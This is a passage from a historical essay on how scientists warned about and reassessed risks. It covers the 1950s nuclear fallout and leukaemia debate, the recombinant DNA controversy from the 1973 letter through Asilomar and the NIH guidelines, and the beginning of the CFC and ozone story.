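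Both reviews nearly ignored cancer, according to Caron's *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (2003), which quotes the British epidemiologist Richard Doll's recollection that nobody could yet put a number on the risk. With little guidance from the reviews, newspapers and politicians made their own claims. That October the *Washington Post* ran the headline "Tenfold Rise in A-Tests Seen as Safe" and credited the conclusion to the Academy's committee. Sturtevant, a member, wrote to the paper that the committee had concluded no such thing. In the same month Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, said that several parts of the world had "already passed the danger point". Walter Selove, a physicist whose committee had supplied the information, told a reporter that this was possible but by no means certain, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Selove Calls Radioactive Danger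 Great* (1956). Selove made this correction even though he was on Stevenson's side and wanted to stop the tests that released large amounts of strontium.

### Edward Lewis's calculation

Edward Lewis, a Caltech geneticist who worked on fruit flies, provided the missing estimate of leukaemia risk. He collected data on four groups of people who had received large doses of radiation: survivors of the atomic bombings, patients given X-rays for a spinal disease, infants given X-rays for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. In a 1955 memo he had thought it unlikely that leukaemia cases would rise in proportion to dose, but he changed his mind after seeing the data. In *Science* in May 1957 he reported that cases rose roughly in proportion to dose, with no sign of a threshold. He put each person's risk at 2 in a million per year for each rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. For comparison,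 natural sources give human bone about 0.15 rad a year.

Most of his subjects had received far more radiation than fallout would ever give anybody, and had received it faster. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory used almost the same risk figure, but considered the data below about 100 roentgens (roughly 100 rad) adequate only for predicting the effects of a single short exposure, while fallout exposed people slowly over a long period.

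To estimate deaths, one multiplies the dose by the number of people exposed and by the risk per unit of dose. Lewis told Congress in June 1957 that fallout was giving Americans about 0.001 rad a year. Suppose that this continued for decades, so that the average person had accumulated thirty years of it, or 0.03 rad. The United States had 172 million people, so the sum is:

172,000,000 people × 0.03 rad × 0.000002 per rad per year ≈ 10 deaths a year

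Lewis estimated that fallout would cause ten leukaemia deaths a year in the United States in the long term, though he thought the current toll was only one to three. Ten deaths a year meant an annual risk of about one in 17 million for each American. Lewis called this "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, "but, after all, it does correspond to somebody". About 11,400 Americans were already dying of leukaemia every year, so statisticians could not have detected ten more deaths.

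Linus Pauling applied the same method to the world's population. On 1 May 1957, a reporter overheard him telling a small group after a lecture that he estimated Britain's first hydrogen bomb test would kill 1,000 people through leukaemia. He had worked from a draft of Lewis's paper, in which 0.002 roentgen a year from strontium-90 gave each person a risk of 5 in a million. Pauling assumed that fission products from 50 megatons of explosions, spread evenly, would give that dose to all 2.5 billion people on Earth, causing 12,500 deaths. The British test would be about a tenth as large, so he put its toll at roughly 1,000.

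Lewis objected in private that fallout does not spread evenly, since winds concentrate it in the northern hemisphere. His criticism of the method was fair, but correcting the error might not have lowered the total, because most people live in the northern hemisphere.

### Two correct conclusions

The Radiation Hazards Committee of the Federation of American Scientists dealt best with this confusion. It grew out of a review by several members in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the federation's *Radiation Hazards* (1956). Selove, by then at the University of Pennsylvania, was its chairman in 1957. That September the committee published a report that drew opposite-sounding conclusions from the same figures.

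One conclusion was that if testing continued at its current rate, strontium-90 would eventually give the average person's bones about half as much radiation as they already received from nature, or about as much as living in a brick house would add. That dose was about one two-thousandth of the smallest dose that doctors had linked to a case of bone cancer. The other conclusion was that, if harm is proportional to dose, the tests held up to the end of 1956 would give leukaemia or bone cancer to 60,000 people, or about one in 40,000 of a population of 2.5 billion.

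Selove told a congressional hearing that both kinds of conclusion were scientifically correct but that either alone was misleading. Supporters of testing tended to quote only the first kind, and supporters of a ban only the second. In its report, the committee rejected both "negligible" and "alarming" as descriptions of the hazard. Its members thought decisions about testing should give fallout moderate weight but rest mainly on other grounds.

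Selove's short version left out a condition. He said that the added radiation *would* cause many deaths, whereas the committee had estimated 60,000 cancers only if there was no threshold. The genetic estimate was less conditional. The committee expected inherited damage from the bombs already exploded to kill at least thousands of people over the generations, and probably tens of thousands, and almost all geneticists accepted its reasoning.

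### The hearings and the panels

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held two weeks of public hearings on fallout in May and June 1957. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Agrees to Inspection to Enforce Interim Test Ban* (1957), the witnesses hardly disagreed about how much radiation people were receiving. Muller, Sturtevant and two other leading geneticists all said that genetic damage is proportional to dose. Selove estimated that past tests would eventually cause 25,000 to 100,000 cancers. He assumed that natural radiation causes 5 to 10% of leukaemia and bone cancer, and that strontium from the tests would add 5 to 10% to natural radiation. On these assumptions, the tests would increase these cancers by 0.25 to 1%, in a generation in which some 10 million people would die of them anyway. His estimate agreed well with others, but this was not independent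 confirmation, because he had taken the first assumption from Lewis.

The dispute over cancer was about which side had to prove its case. Shields Warren, a pathologist who had run the AEC's biology division, said he was not convinced that strontium-90 would cause any additional leukaemia. When Senator John Bricker remarked that Lewis's figure was an educated guess, Senator Clinton Anderson asked Warren whether the supposedly safe dose was one too. Warren said no, then admitted that it was. Hardin Jones, of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, thought the quarrel was partly about words, since it is very easy to call a very small effect zero.

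By this time the AEC had retreated from Strauss's position. Willard Libby, the chemist who spoke for it on fallout, wrote before the hearings that no scientist claimed there was no risk. He argued that the risk was extremely small compared with others that people accept every day, and that the country had to weigh it against the danger of giving up tests without a safe disarmament agreement. He told the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer, who had publicly called for an end to testing, that fallout was less of a cancer risk than a watch with a luminous dial. Strauss had made a claim about biology that the evidence did not support, whereas Libby relied mainly on a judgement about what was worth risking for defence, which leukaemia data could not refute.

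In 1959 a committee advising the Surgeon General, which included Lewis, said it was unwise for one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. President Eisenhower agreed, and that August he set up a separate Federal Radiation Council to write safety standards.

In 1955 the Federation of American Scientists supported a United Nations study, arguing that people would trust the results more if an international group of scientists had assessed them. That December the General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, with scientists from fifteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee left the threshold question open. In its first report, in 1958, it estimated leukaemia cases from fallout both with and without a threshold dose below which radiation causes no leukaemia. With a threshold, the estimate could be zero. The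 American Academy reported in a follow-up that nothing since 1956 called for a drastic revision of its earlier recommendations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Report on Radiation Effects* (1960).

### Pauling's petition and the debate with Teller

On 3 June 1957 Pauling released an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing, signed by about 2,000 American scientists, of whom about half were biologists and few were physicists. By January 1958, when he took a version to the United Nations, he had more than 9,000 signatures from 43 countries. The signers of the American appeal declared that every added amount of radiation damages human health, and that a test ban could be a first step towards disarmament. Geneticists could vouch for much of the claim about radiation, but they had no special knowledge of disarmament.

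Joel Hildebrand, a chemist at the University of California, refused to sign the statement. He told Pauling that it was misleading without a comparison to natural radiation and X-rays, and that scientists have no special wisdom about diplomacy. He then made a political judgment of his own, agreeing with Libby that freedom was worth some lives. George Beadle, who ran Caltech's biology division, saw people on both sides mixing politics with science. Those who thought more bombs prevented war dismissed the hazard, while those who thought more bombs made war more likely used "arguments that sound scientific but are not".

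On 20 February 1958 Pauling debated Edward Teller on KQED, a San Francisco television station. Melinda Gormley and Melissae Fellet reconstruct the broadcast in *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Pauling said that continued testing would give 15,000 children a year disease-causing mutations. Teller replied that nobody had shown with decent statistics that the small doses from fallout cause cancer or leukaemia. He said there might be damage or none, and that very small amounts of radioactivity might even be helpful. He argued that it was too early to give up the tests without proof of harm.

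Teller and Pauling were further apart on values. Teller said the country must avoid war unless human freedom was at stake. Pauling put avoiding nuclear war first. They also disagreed about political facts, such as whether a test ban would make peace more likely, but both thought existing stockpiles deterred war.

Gormley and Fellet admire the debate because viewers could see that each man's values affected his argument, and because the moderator left the decision to the public. They have a point, but the format misrepresented the genetics. Viewers saw one scientist who was worried about mutations and one who wasn't, although the leading geneticists who had testified the year before all agreed that such damage rises in proportion to dose. This was false balance, though the same format gave a fairer picture of leukaemia, on which qualified specialists did disagree.

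Gormley and Fellet think Teller came across better. In Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, the arms control writer Michael Krepon judges that the argument from freedom won. They all based their verdicts on watching the performance rather than asking the audience.

### Strontium in baby teeth

The exposure figures in these arguments were mostly averages, which parents could not easily connect with their own children. In St. Louis, scientists and local volunteers, including the biologist Barry Commoner, formed the Committee for Nuclear Information. In December 1958 it began asking families to send in their children's baby teeth. A tooth absorbs strontium as it forms and retains it, so the researchers could compare children born in different years. Their first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in the teeth rose through the early 1950s. Families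 eventually sent in around 300,000 teeth.

The survey helped settle how much strontium was getting into children. It could not show how many would fall ill, because that still depended on the risk per unit of dose. Campaigners didn't always distinguish the two. In April 1963 the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the main American group against testing, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* in which dentists reported that strontium-90 in baby teeth had risen sixteenfold in five years. They called the isotope a potential cause of leukaemia but gave no dose. A sixteenfold rise in a very small quantity may still be very small, and the opponents of testing were quoting only their half of Selove's pair.

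### How much fallout contributed to the treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. The treaty's terms don't settle whether the scientists who warned about fallout deserve credit for it, because a ban on open-air tests would be expected whether the negotiators wanted to protect children's bones from fallout or to detect violations. In June 1957 the Federation's executive committee had pointed out that large bombs produced most of the fallout and were also the only ones that other countries could reliably detect from outside.

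Worry about fallout was not enough to produce a treaty in 1957 or to prevent new tests in 1962. Fear was high in 1957, and it put pressure on governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japanese Protest Bomb Tests* (1957) reported that Japan's leaders said they would rally world opinion against the British tests because of contaminated rain, soil and crops. Yet disarmament talks in London collapsed that September. In October Eisenhower told the Japanese prime minister that the United States could not stop testing without limits on weapons production and inspection against surprise attack, according to the Federation's *Test Ban* (1957). The United States and the Soviet Union suspended tests from November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States returned to atmospheric testing in April 1962. According to Caron, strontium levels in American milk had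 dropped during the pause, and public fear had dropped with them.

Three other things had changed by 1963. Soviet scientists had shown that they could keep improving weapons through underground tests, and Krepon thinks this made Nikita Khrushchev ready to sign. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and given their leaders a reason to want an agreement. The negotiators had also given up on a complete ban and left out underground tests, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

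The main effect of the warnings about fallout was to make nuclear tests a political issue. They also made a partial ban worth having, since a treaty that let the arms race continue could still offer voters cleaner milk. In his television address on 26 July 1963, Kennedy named freedom from fallout among the treaty's benefits. He conceded that the number of children harmed might look statistically small, but said that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. Graham, in his study of opinion surveys, classes the test ban as a partial success for public opinion, which seems about right. The missile crisis and the detection problem better explain why the treaty came in 1963 and took the form it did.

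### After testing went underground

People who opposed testing because of fallout could be satisfied without disarmament. Teller and two colleagues had seen this in June 1957, when they told Eisenhower that they could already build a bomb with 95% less fallout and could make the rest negligible with probably four or five more years of tests. The Los Alamos chapter of the Federation replied that the choice that mattered was between war and peace, not between clean and dirty bombs. Underground testing answered the health objection more thoroughly than a clean bomb could, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Some underground explosions also leaked radioactive material.

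American concern about testing fell sharply after 1963. This was mostly reasonable with regard to fallout, because exposure was falling too. But Pauling and many of his allies had wanted an end to testing as a first step towards disarmament, and as concern about fallout faded they lost their most persuasive argument for going further. The Federation's leaders had warned in 1957 that concentrating on radiation might obscure the other reasons to stop testing.

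The dispute over small doses continued after the tests ended. The Environmental Protection Agency took over the Federal Radiation Council's powers in 1970, and the National Academy of Sciences went on reviewing low-level radiation for the government. Its 2006 review found the evidence consistent with cancer risk rising linearly with dose, with no threshold, although the French academies of science and medicine had doubted this the year before. In 2023 the INWORKS study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers whose total dose was below 10 rad. The geneticists of the 1950s were surest about inherited damage, which has proved harder to find. Radiation causes it in mice, but long studies of the children of atomic bomb survivors have shown no clear increase.

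Regulators have mostly kept the linear assumption as a cautious rule, though critics still call it needlessly expensive. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the assumption and to finish revising its rules by November 2026. The order's stated purpose was to speed up the licensing of reactors, and no new measurement had prompted it.

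## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

In 1973 a group of biologists warned about organisms that almost nobody had made yet. They had no case of illness to point to, whereas fallout was already in people's bones when scientists argued about its dangers. The biologists suspended some of their own experiments, wrote safety rules and, within a decade, dropped most of the rules. Many scientists consider this a model of how to warn responsibly, but some historians think the biologists alarmed the public by accident and then hurried to keep Congress from regulating them.

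### The technique and the feared harm

Many bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. They copy these rings when they divide, and sometimes pass them to other bacteria. In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs. The cuts leave "sticky" ends, which will join to any other ends that the same enzyme has cut. A biologist can use EcoRI to cut both a plasmid and DNA from a toad or a virus, then mix the two. Some of the rings close again with foreign DNA in them. Bacteria that take up these rings copy the foreign gene every time they divide, so by the next day there are billions of copies to study.

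Researchers usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, in a strain called K-12 that had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s. Its wild relatives live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. A dangerous gene put into K-12 might therefore leave the laboratory in a worker's intestine and spread.

In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting other colleagues. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the controversy, recounts this in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). SV40 was an uncomfortable choice because it had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people, though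 with no apparent effect on their cancer rates.

In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar to discuss tumour viruses, and they found no evidence that any virus they worked with caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale remarked that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, since the victims might have no connection with the research.

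### The letter and the moratorium

That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, in about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and agreed to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some biologists requesting plasmids planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up.

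Berg met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974, and in July *Science* published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), with eleven signatures. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

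The letter described how harm could occur and proposed a remedy, but did not estimate how likely the harm was. Its signers acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. Many biologists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

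### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people came to the second Asilomar meeting, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of MIT opened it by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate scheme of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience with such organisms. When Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England,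 won support for "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The critics' group Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this research alone, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and mentioned that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

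The organisers worked through the night on a statement and had until noon to get it approved. Participants voted overwhelmingly to continue the work with appropriate safeguards, then argued about the details. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. In the final show of hands, only four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. A vote on an unfinished text, taken minutes before lunch, is weak evidence of what each person believed, but on Miller's account a consensus requires only joint acceptance. The NIH advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules.

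### How the rules matched containment to risk

The final version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, rests on the principle that the stronger the suspected danger, the stronger the barriers should be. The scheme in simplified form was:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
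| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Also a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammalian DNA into bacteria | Also gloves, lowered air pressure to keep germs in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Also air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and rigorously tested weak bacteria |
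| Too high for existing containment | Copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens | Do not do the experiment |

The organisers described the ratings as partly intuitive. They rated mammalian DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They also expected later evidence to raise or lower experiments' ratings, and recommended annual workshops to reassess the risks.

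NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they governed its laboratories and everyone it funded from that day, as NIH (1976) announced. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They numbered the physical precautions P1 to P4 and rated the weakness of the bacteria separately. To earn the middle biological rating, researchers had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million would keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. If an accident released a million such cells, the expected number of survivors would be:

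1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01

About one in a hundred accidents of that size would therefore leave a survivor, which would still have to multiply and do harm. With both kinds of barrier in place, the failure of one was not a disaster.

### Why the scientists could agree

The organisers asked only how to do the experiments safely. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that they explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Participants who disagreed about designer babies could still vote for the same precautions, such as gloves and air locks. The organisers also asked speakers to say little about benefits.

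Few laboratories could do the work. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people were involved that things could be kept more or less under control. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the American research, and a biologist who broke the rules risked losing a grant. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, counts this among the main reasons the system worked.

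Commercial interests had not yet divided the field, although they were beginning to. At least four of the scientists at Asilomar worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric, and Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method three months before the meeting. The summary statement said that the technique had no practical use so far and left its industrial hazards to be considered later. In 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on the method.

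The organisers got an agreement in three and a half days by leaving out every question except laboratory safety. But outsiders had never agreed to that limit, and they soon raised the other questions.

### The dispute goes public

Sources disagree about how newspapers received Asilomar. Fredrickson calls the coverage generally laudatory and respectful. In 1977, Time described an eruption of scare headlines and exaggerated prophecies of doom. Both may be right, since people who had not attended the conference also wrote about it. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing within two months of the conference.

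The best-known local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for moderate-risk work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a hearing for 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. The Harvard biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard spoke against the plan. In July the City Council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local citizens, none of them a molecular biologist, to investigate. Its members included a nurse, a former mayor who sold heating oil, and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher at Tufts University who later wrote a history of the controversy.

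The board members listened to both sides for months and questioned the scientists in a kind of mock trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra safeguards such as oversight by a city committee and tests of the bacteria for drug resistance. The council passed an ordinance along these lines in February. The board had reached much the same conclusion as the experts, although many biologists had feared that laypeople would panic. Its recommendation carried more weight in the city because its members had no grants at stake.

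Some eminent scientists objected to more than the safety arrangements. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life. He asked whether a few scientists had the right to interfere irreversibly with evolution to satisfy their curiosity, and compared the Asilomar organisers to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at Caltech, thought that a natural barrier had long separated bacteria from higher organisms and that breaching it might have consequences nobody could foresee. Experiments could test whether K-12 would colonise an intestine, but they could hardly test Sinsheimer's fear, because he predicted no particular harm. They also had no bearing on Chargaff's question about rights.

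Meanwhile, several signatories of the 1974 letter were deciding that they had been too alarmed. By early 1978, Berg was preparing a joint statement in which they called their earlier fears exaggerated and opposed special legislation.

Members of Congress introduced a series of bills in 1977. Some would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risk, and others would have licensed laboratories. Four committees held long hearings. Two major bills, Kennedy's S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, passed their full committees, but neither reached the floor before that Congress ended in 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service brief *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Biologists had lobbied hard against them. In the summer of 1977, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference, which had raised the alarm four years earlier, signed an open letter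 warning Congress against overregulation.

### The evidence that changed expert judgment

In the earliest relevant experiments, British researchers tested whether K-12 could settle in the human gut. Anderson and William Smith presented results at Asilomar suggesting that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. That June, they reported in print that volunteers who swallowed the strain got rid of it within days. However, the volunteers were few and healthy, and the results could not show what would happen in patients after antibiotics had killed their normal gut bacteria.

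Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had been among the most cautious biologists. A month after the Berg letter, he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum urging tighter restrictions in some areas. While then trying to build a weakened strain of K-12, he found that even the ordinary strain was poorly equipped to survive in an intestine. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into these bacteria posed essentially no danger to people if researchers followed the rules. His original fears seem to have been sincere, since he had stopped some of his own experiments in 1974.

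In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could make K-12 cause epidemics. To cause one, the strain would have to colonise the gut, resist the body's defences, cause illness and spread to other people, which takes many genes working together. Researchers had already tried and failed to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes from dysentery bacteria. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to NIH that the participants unanimously thought foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause epidemics.

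His summary covered only one strain and one kind of harm, which was less than many readers assumed. Some participants still wanted research on whether K-12 could pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria in the gut, and on harm to individual workers that would not spread into an epidemic. Much of the evidence was also older than the meeting. Fredrickson points out that the plasmid group at Asilomar had made similar calculations about K-12, but the debate went too fast for people to absorb them. At Falmouth, more of the participants knew how bacteria cause disease.

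Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH carried out the most direct test, in a maximum-containment laboratory. They inserted the entire DNA of the polyoma virus into K-12 to see whether mice exposed to the bacteria would catch the virus, which infects mice at very low doses and can cause tumours in rodents. Mice that ate the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Injecting purified recombinant DNA containing two copies of the virus end to end did infect some mice, although far less readily than the virus itself. Critics replied that a test of one virus in one animal species could not represent every possible hazard, and that the DNA injections showed that recombinant molecules could cause infection. *Science* did not publish the first results until March 1979, so they cannot have been the main reason that experts changed their minds in 1977.

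Other laboratories produced reassuring results without setting out to. In 1977 two groups discovered that the genes of animals and their viruses are often interrupted by stretches of DNA that the cell must edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so random pieces of animal DNA would seldom produce a working toxin or hormone in *E. coli*. This removed much of the worry about experiments on mammalian DNA, though not about genes that a researcher had already edited. Cohen and a colleague also showed that *E. coli* could join DNA from different species inside a living cell. Opponents of the bills took this to mean that such molecules had always formed in nature, but the researchers had induced the bacteria to take up the DNA, so the experiment did not show how often this happens in the wild.

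### Relaxing the guidelines

NIH was slow to act on the new evidence because it had written no clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. Berg and colleagues had called for continuing reassessment, but nobody had worked out who could propose a change or how NIH would decide on it. Walters thinks the lack of a procedure did more harm than the strictness of the original rules, because a proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 Singer was complaining that the advisory committee had begun to resemble a ponderous regulatory agency.

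Under the revised guidelines of December 1978, NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before the committee met, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, including six who were not biologists. The rules then changed quickly. Johnson recounts that in January 1980 NIH lowered the physical precautions for many experiments with K-12, the bacterial strain used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies, and let most of those researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. It loosened more requirements that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

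In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, who had both been at Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary and abolishing the penalties. The committee at first published a version of their plan. Susan Gottesman, who led a working group on the revision, offered an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee chose her plan by 17 votes to 3, and it took effect that April.

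Two months later the committee considered whether to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, a question that Asilomar had put aside. It decided that a 1972 international treaty already did so. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, but defectors later revealed that it had run a large secret weapons programme, part of which used genetic engineering. According to Grace, Baltimore has since said that natural organisms are still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. Even so, a government was trying to create the risk that the scientists excluded in 1975, and laboratory containment rules could not have prevented it.

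### Correction, or closing ranks

The historian Susan Wright thinks that politics did more than biology to produce the new consensus. Her *Molecular Politics* (1994) draws on the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which scientists discussed concentrating on epidemics because that danger was the easiest to rule out. Gorbach's summary of Falmouth reached Washington while the bills were pending, and the full proceedings followed almost a year later. Krimsky criticises an earlier step in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), where he argues that molecular biologists made themselves the natural people to solve the problem by defining it as laboratory safety.

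*Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, an account from the National Academies, finds that official interest in regulating the field rose and fell with the perceived risk. That pattern fits either explanation, so telling them apart requires looking at individuals and particular claims. Watson changed sides by February 1975, and Singer identified the weak point in his position when she asked what had changed. Curtiss changed his mind after two years of trying to find out what K-12 could do. The specialists at Falmouth mostly had less to gain from cloning genes than the molecular biologists did. Other industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same time, according to Walters, although their scientists faced no threat from Congress. This supports the case for correction only slightly, because scientists abroad read the same papers and wanted to do the same experiments.

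The later safety record is also fair evidence on whether experts were right to relax their caution. Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the accidents that never happened, since the participants could not have known there would be none, and he is right about the decision to be cautious. The precautions might explain why nobody fell ill before 1978. But after 1981 thousands of laboratories worked with K-12 under few special rules, and no known epidemic has come from it.

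So the lower estimate of the danger from K-12 corrected an earlier overestimate. Wright shows that scientists rushed the new estimate and overstated its scope, but not that it was wrong. Her argument about regulation is stronger. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, though several of the failed bills would have. Tests of how a weak bacterium behaves in the gut gave little guidance on who should oversee a factory growing thousands of litres of engineered cells. On that question, biologists were defending a political preference, and many had a stake in the outcome. Most companies ended up following the guidelines voluntarily.

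The caution was also cheap. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the relations between science and democracy, makes a broader criticism that applies whether or not the biologists were right about K-12. In a January 2025 article in *Science*, whose abstract the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, he argues that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He thinks this protected their independence for a time but eventually made people distrust them. The effect on trust is hard to test, because trust in science has risen and fallen for many reasons since 1975. Cambridge offers some support for his view that the public could have had a larger role. The city gave its residents a real say, they allowed the research, and Cambridge became one of the world's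 main centres of biotechnology. But it was a university town, and other places might have decided differently.

### Whether it could happen again

Berg came to doubt that scientists could repeat the meeting. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he recalled that most researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He thought commercial interests and conflicts over ethics and religion made newer disputes much harder to settle this way. Imperiale gives a more practical reason, that the tools for altering genes are now cheap and widely available.

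In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting in three incompatible ways, as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an exclusive gathering of an elite. The organisers invited many young researchers and included some topics that the 1975 programme had left out, such as biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. The participants did not agree on a common set of rules. Instead, groups of them wrote separate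 appeals, called entreaties, on subjects that included mirror life.

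## Ozone and climate: standing scientific panels

The Asilomar organisers wanted experts to reassess the risks every year, but nobody had that job. In the disputes over ozone and climate, panels of scientists were responsible for reassessing the risks and published new estimates every few years. These regular reports let scientists change their minds openly, but also gave opponents outdated figures to quote.

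### How spray cans threatened the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators and to push deodorant out of cans. They do not burn or poison people, and they react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases go. Rain does not wash them out of the air, and no known process near the ground destroys them. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart, mostly at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule:

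Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second reaction and can start the cycle again. The atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone explains in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* that if each atom repeats the cycle 10,000 times, chlorine measured in parts per billion can control ozone at ten parts per million.

Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) collects estimates that losing 1% of the ozone lets in about 2% more of this light, and that each extra 1% of light causes about 2% more of the more common skin cancers. Multiplying these effects gives a 4% rise in those cancers for every 1% of ozone lost, so a 7% loss would mean roughly 28% more.

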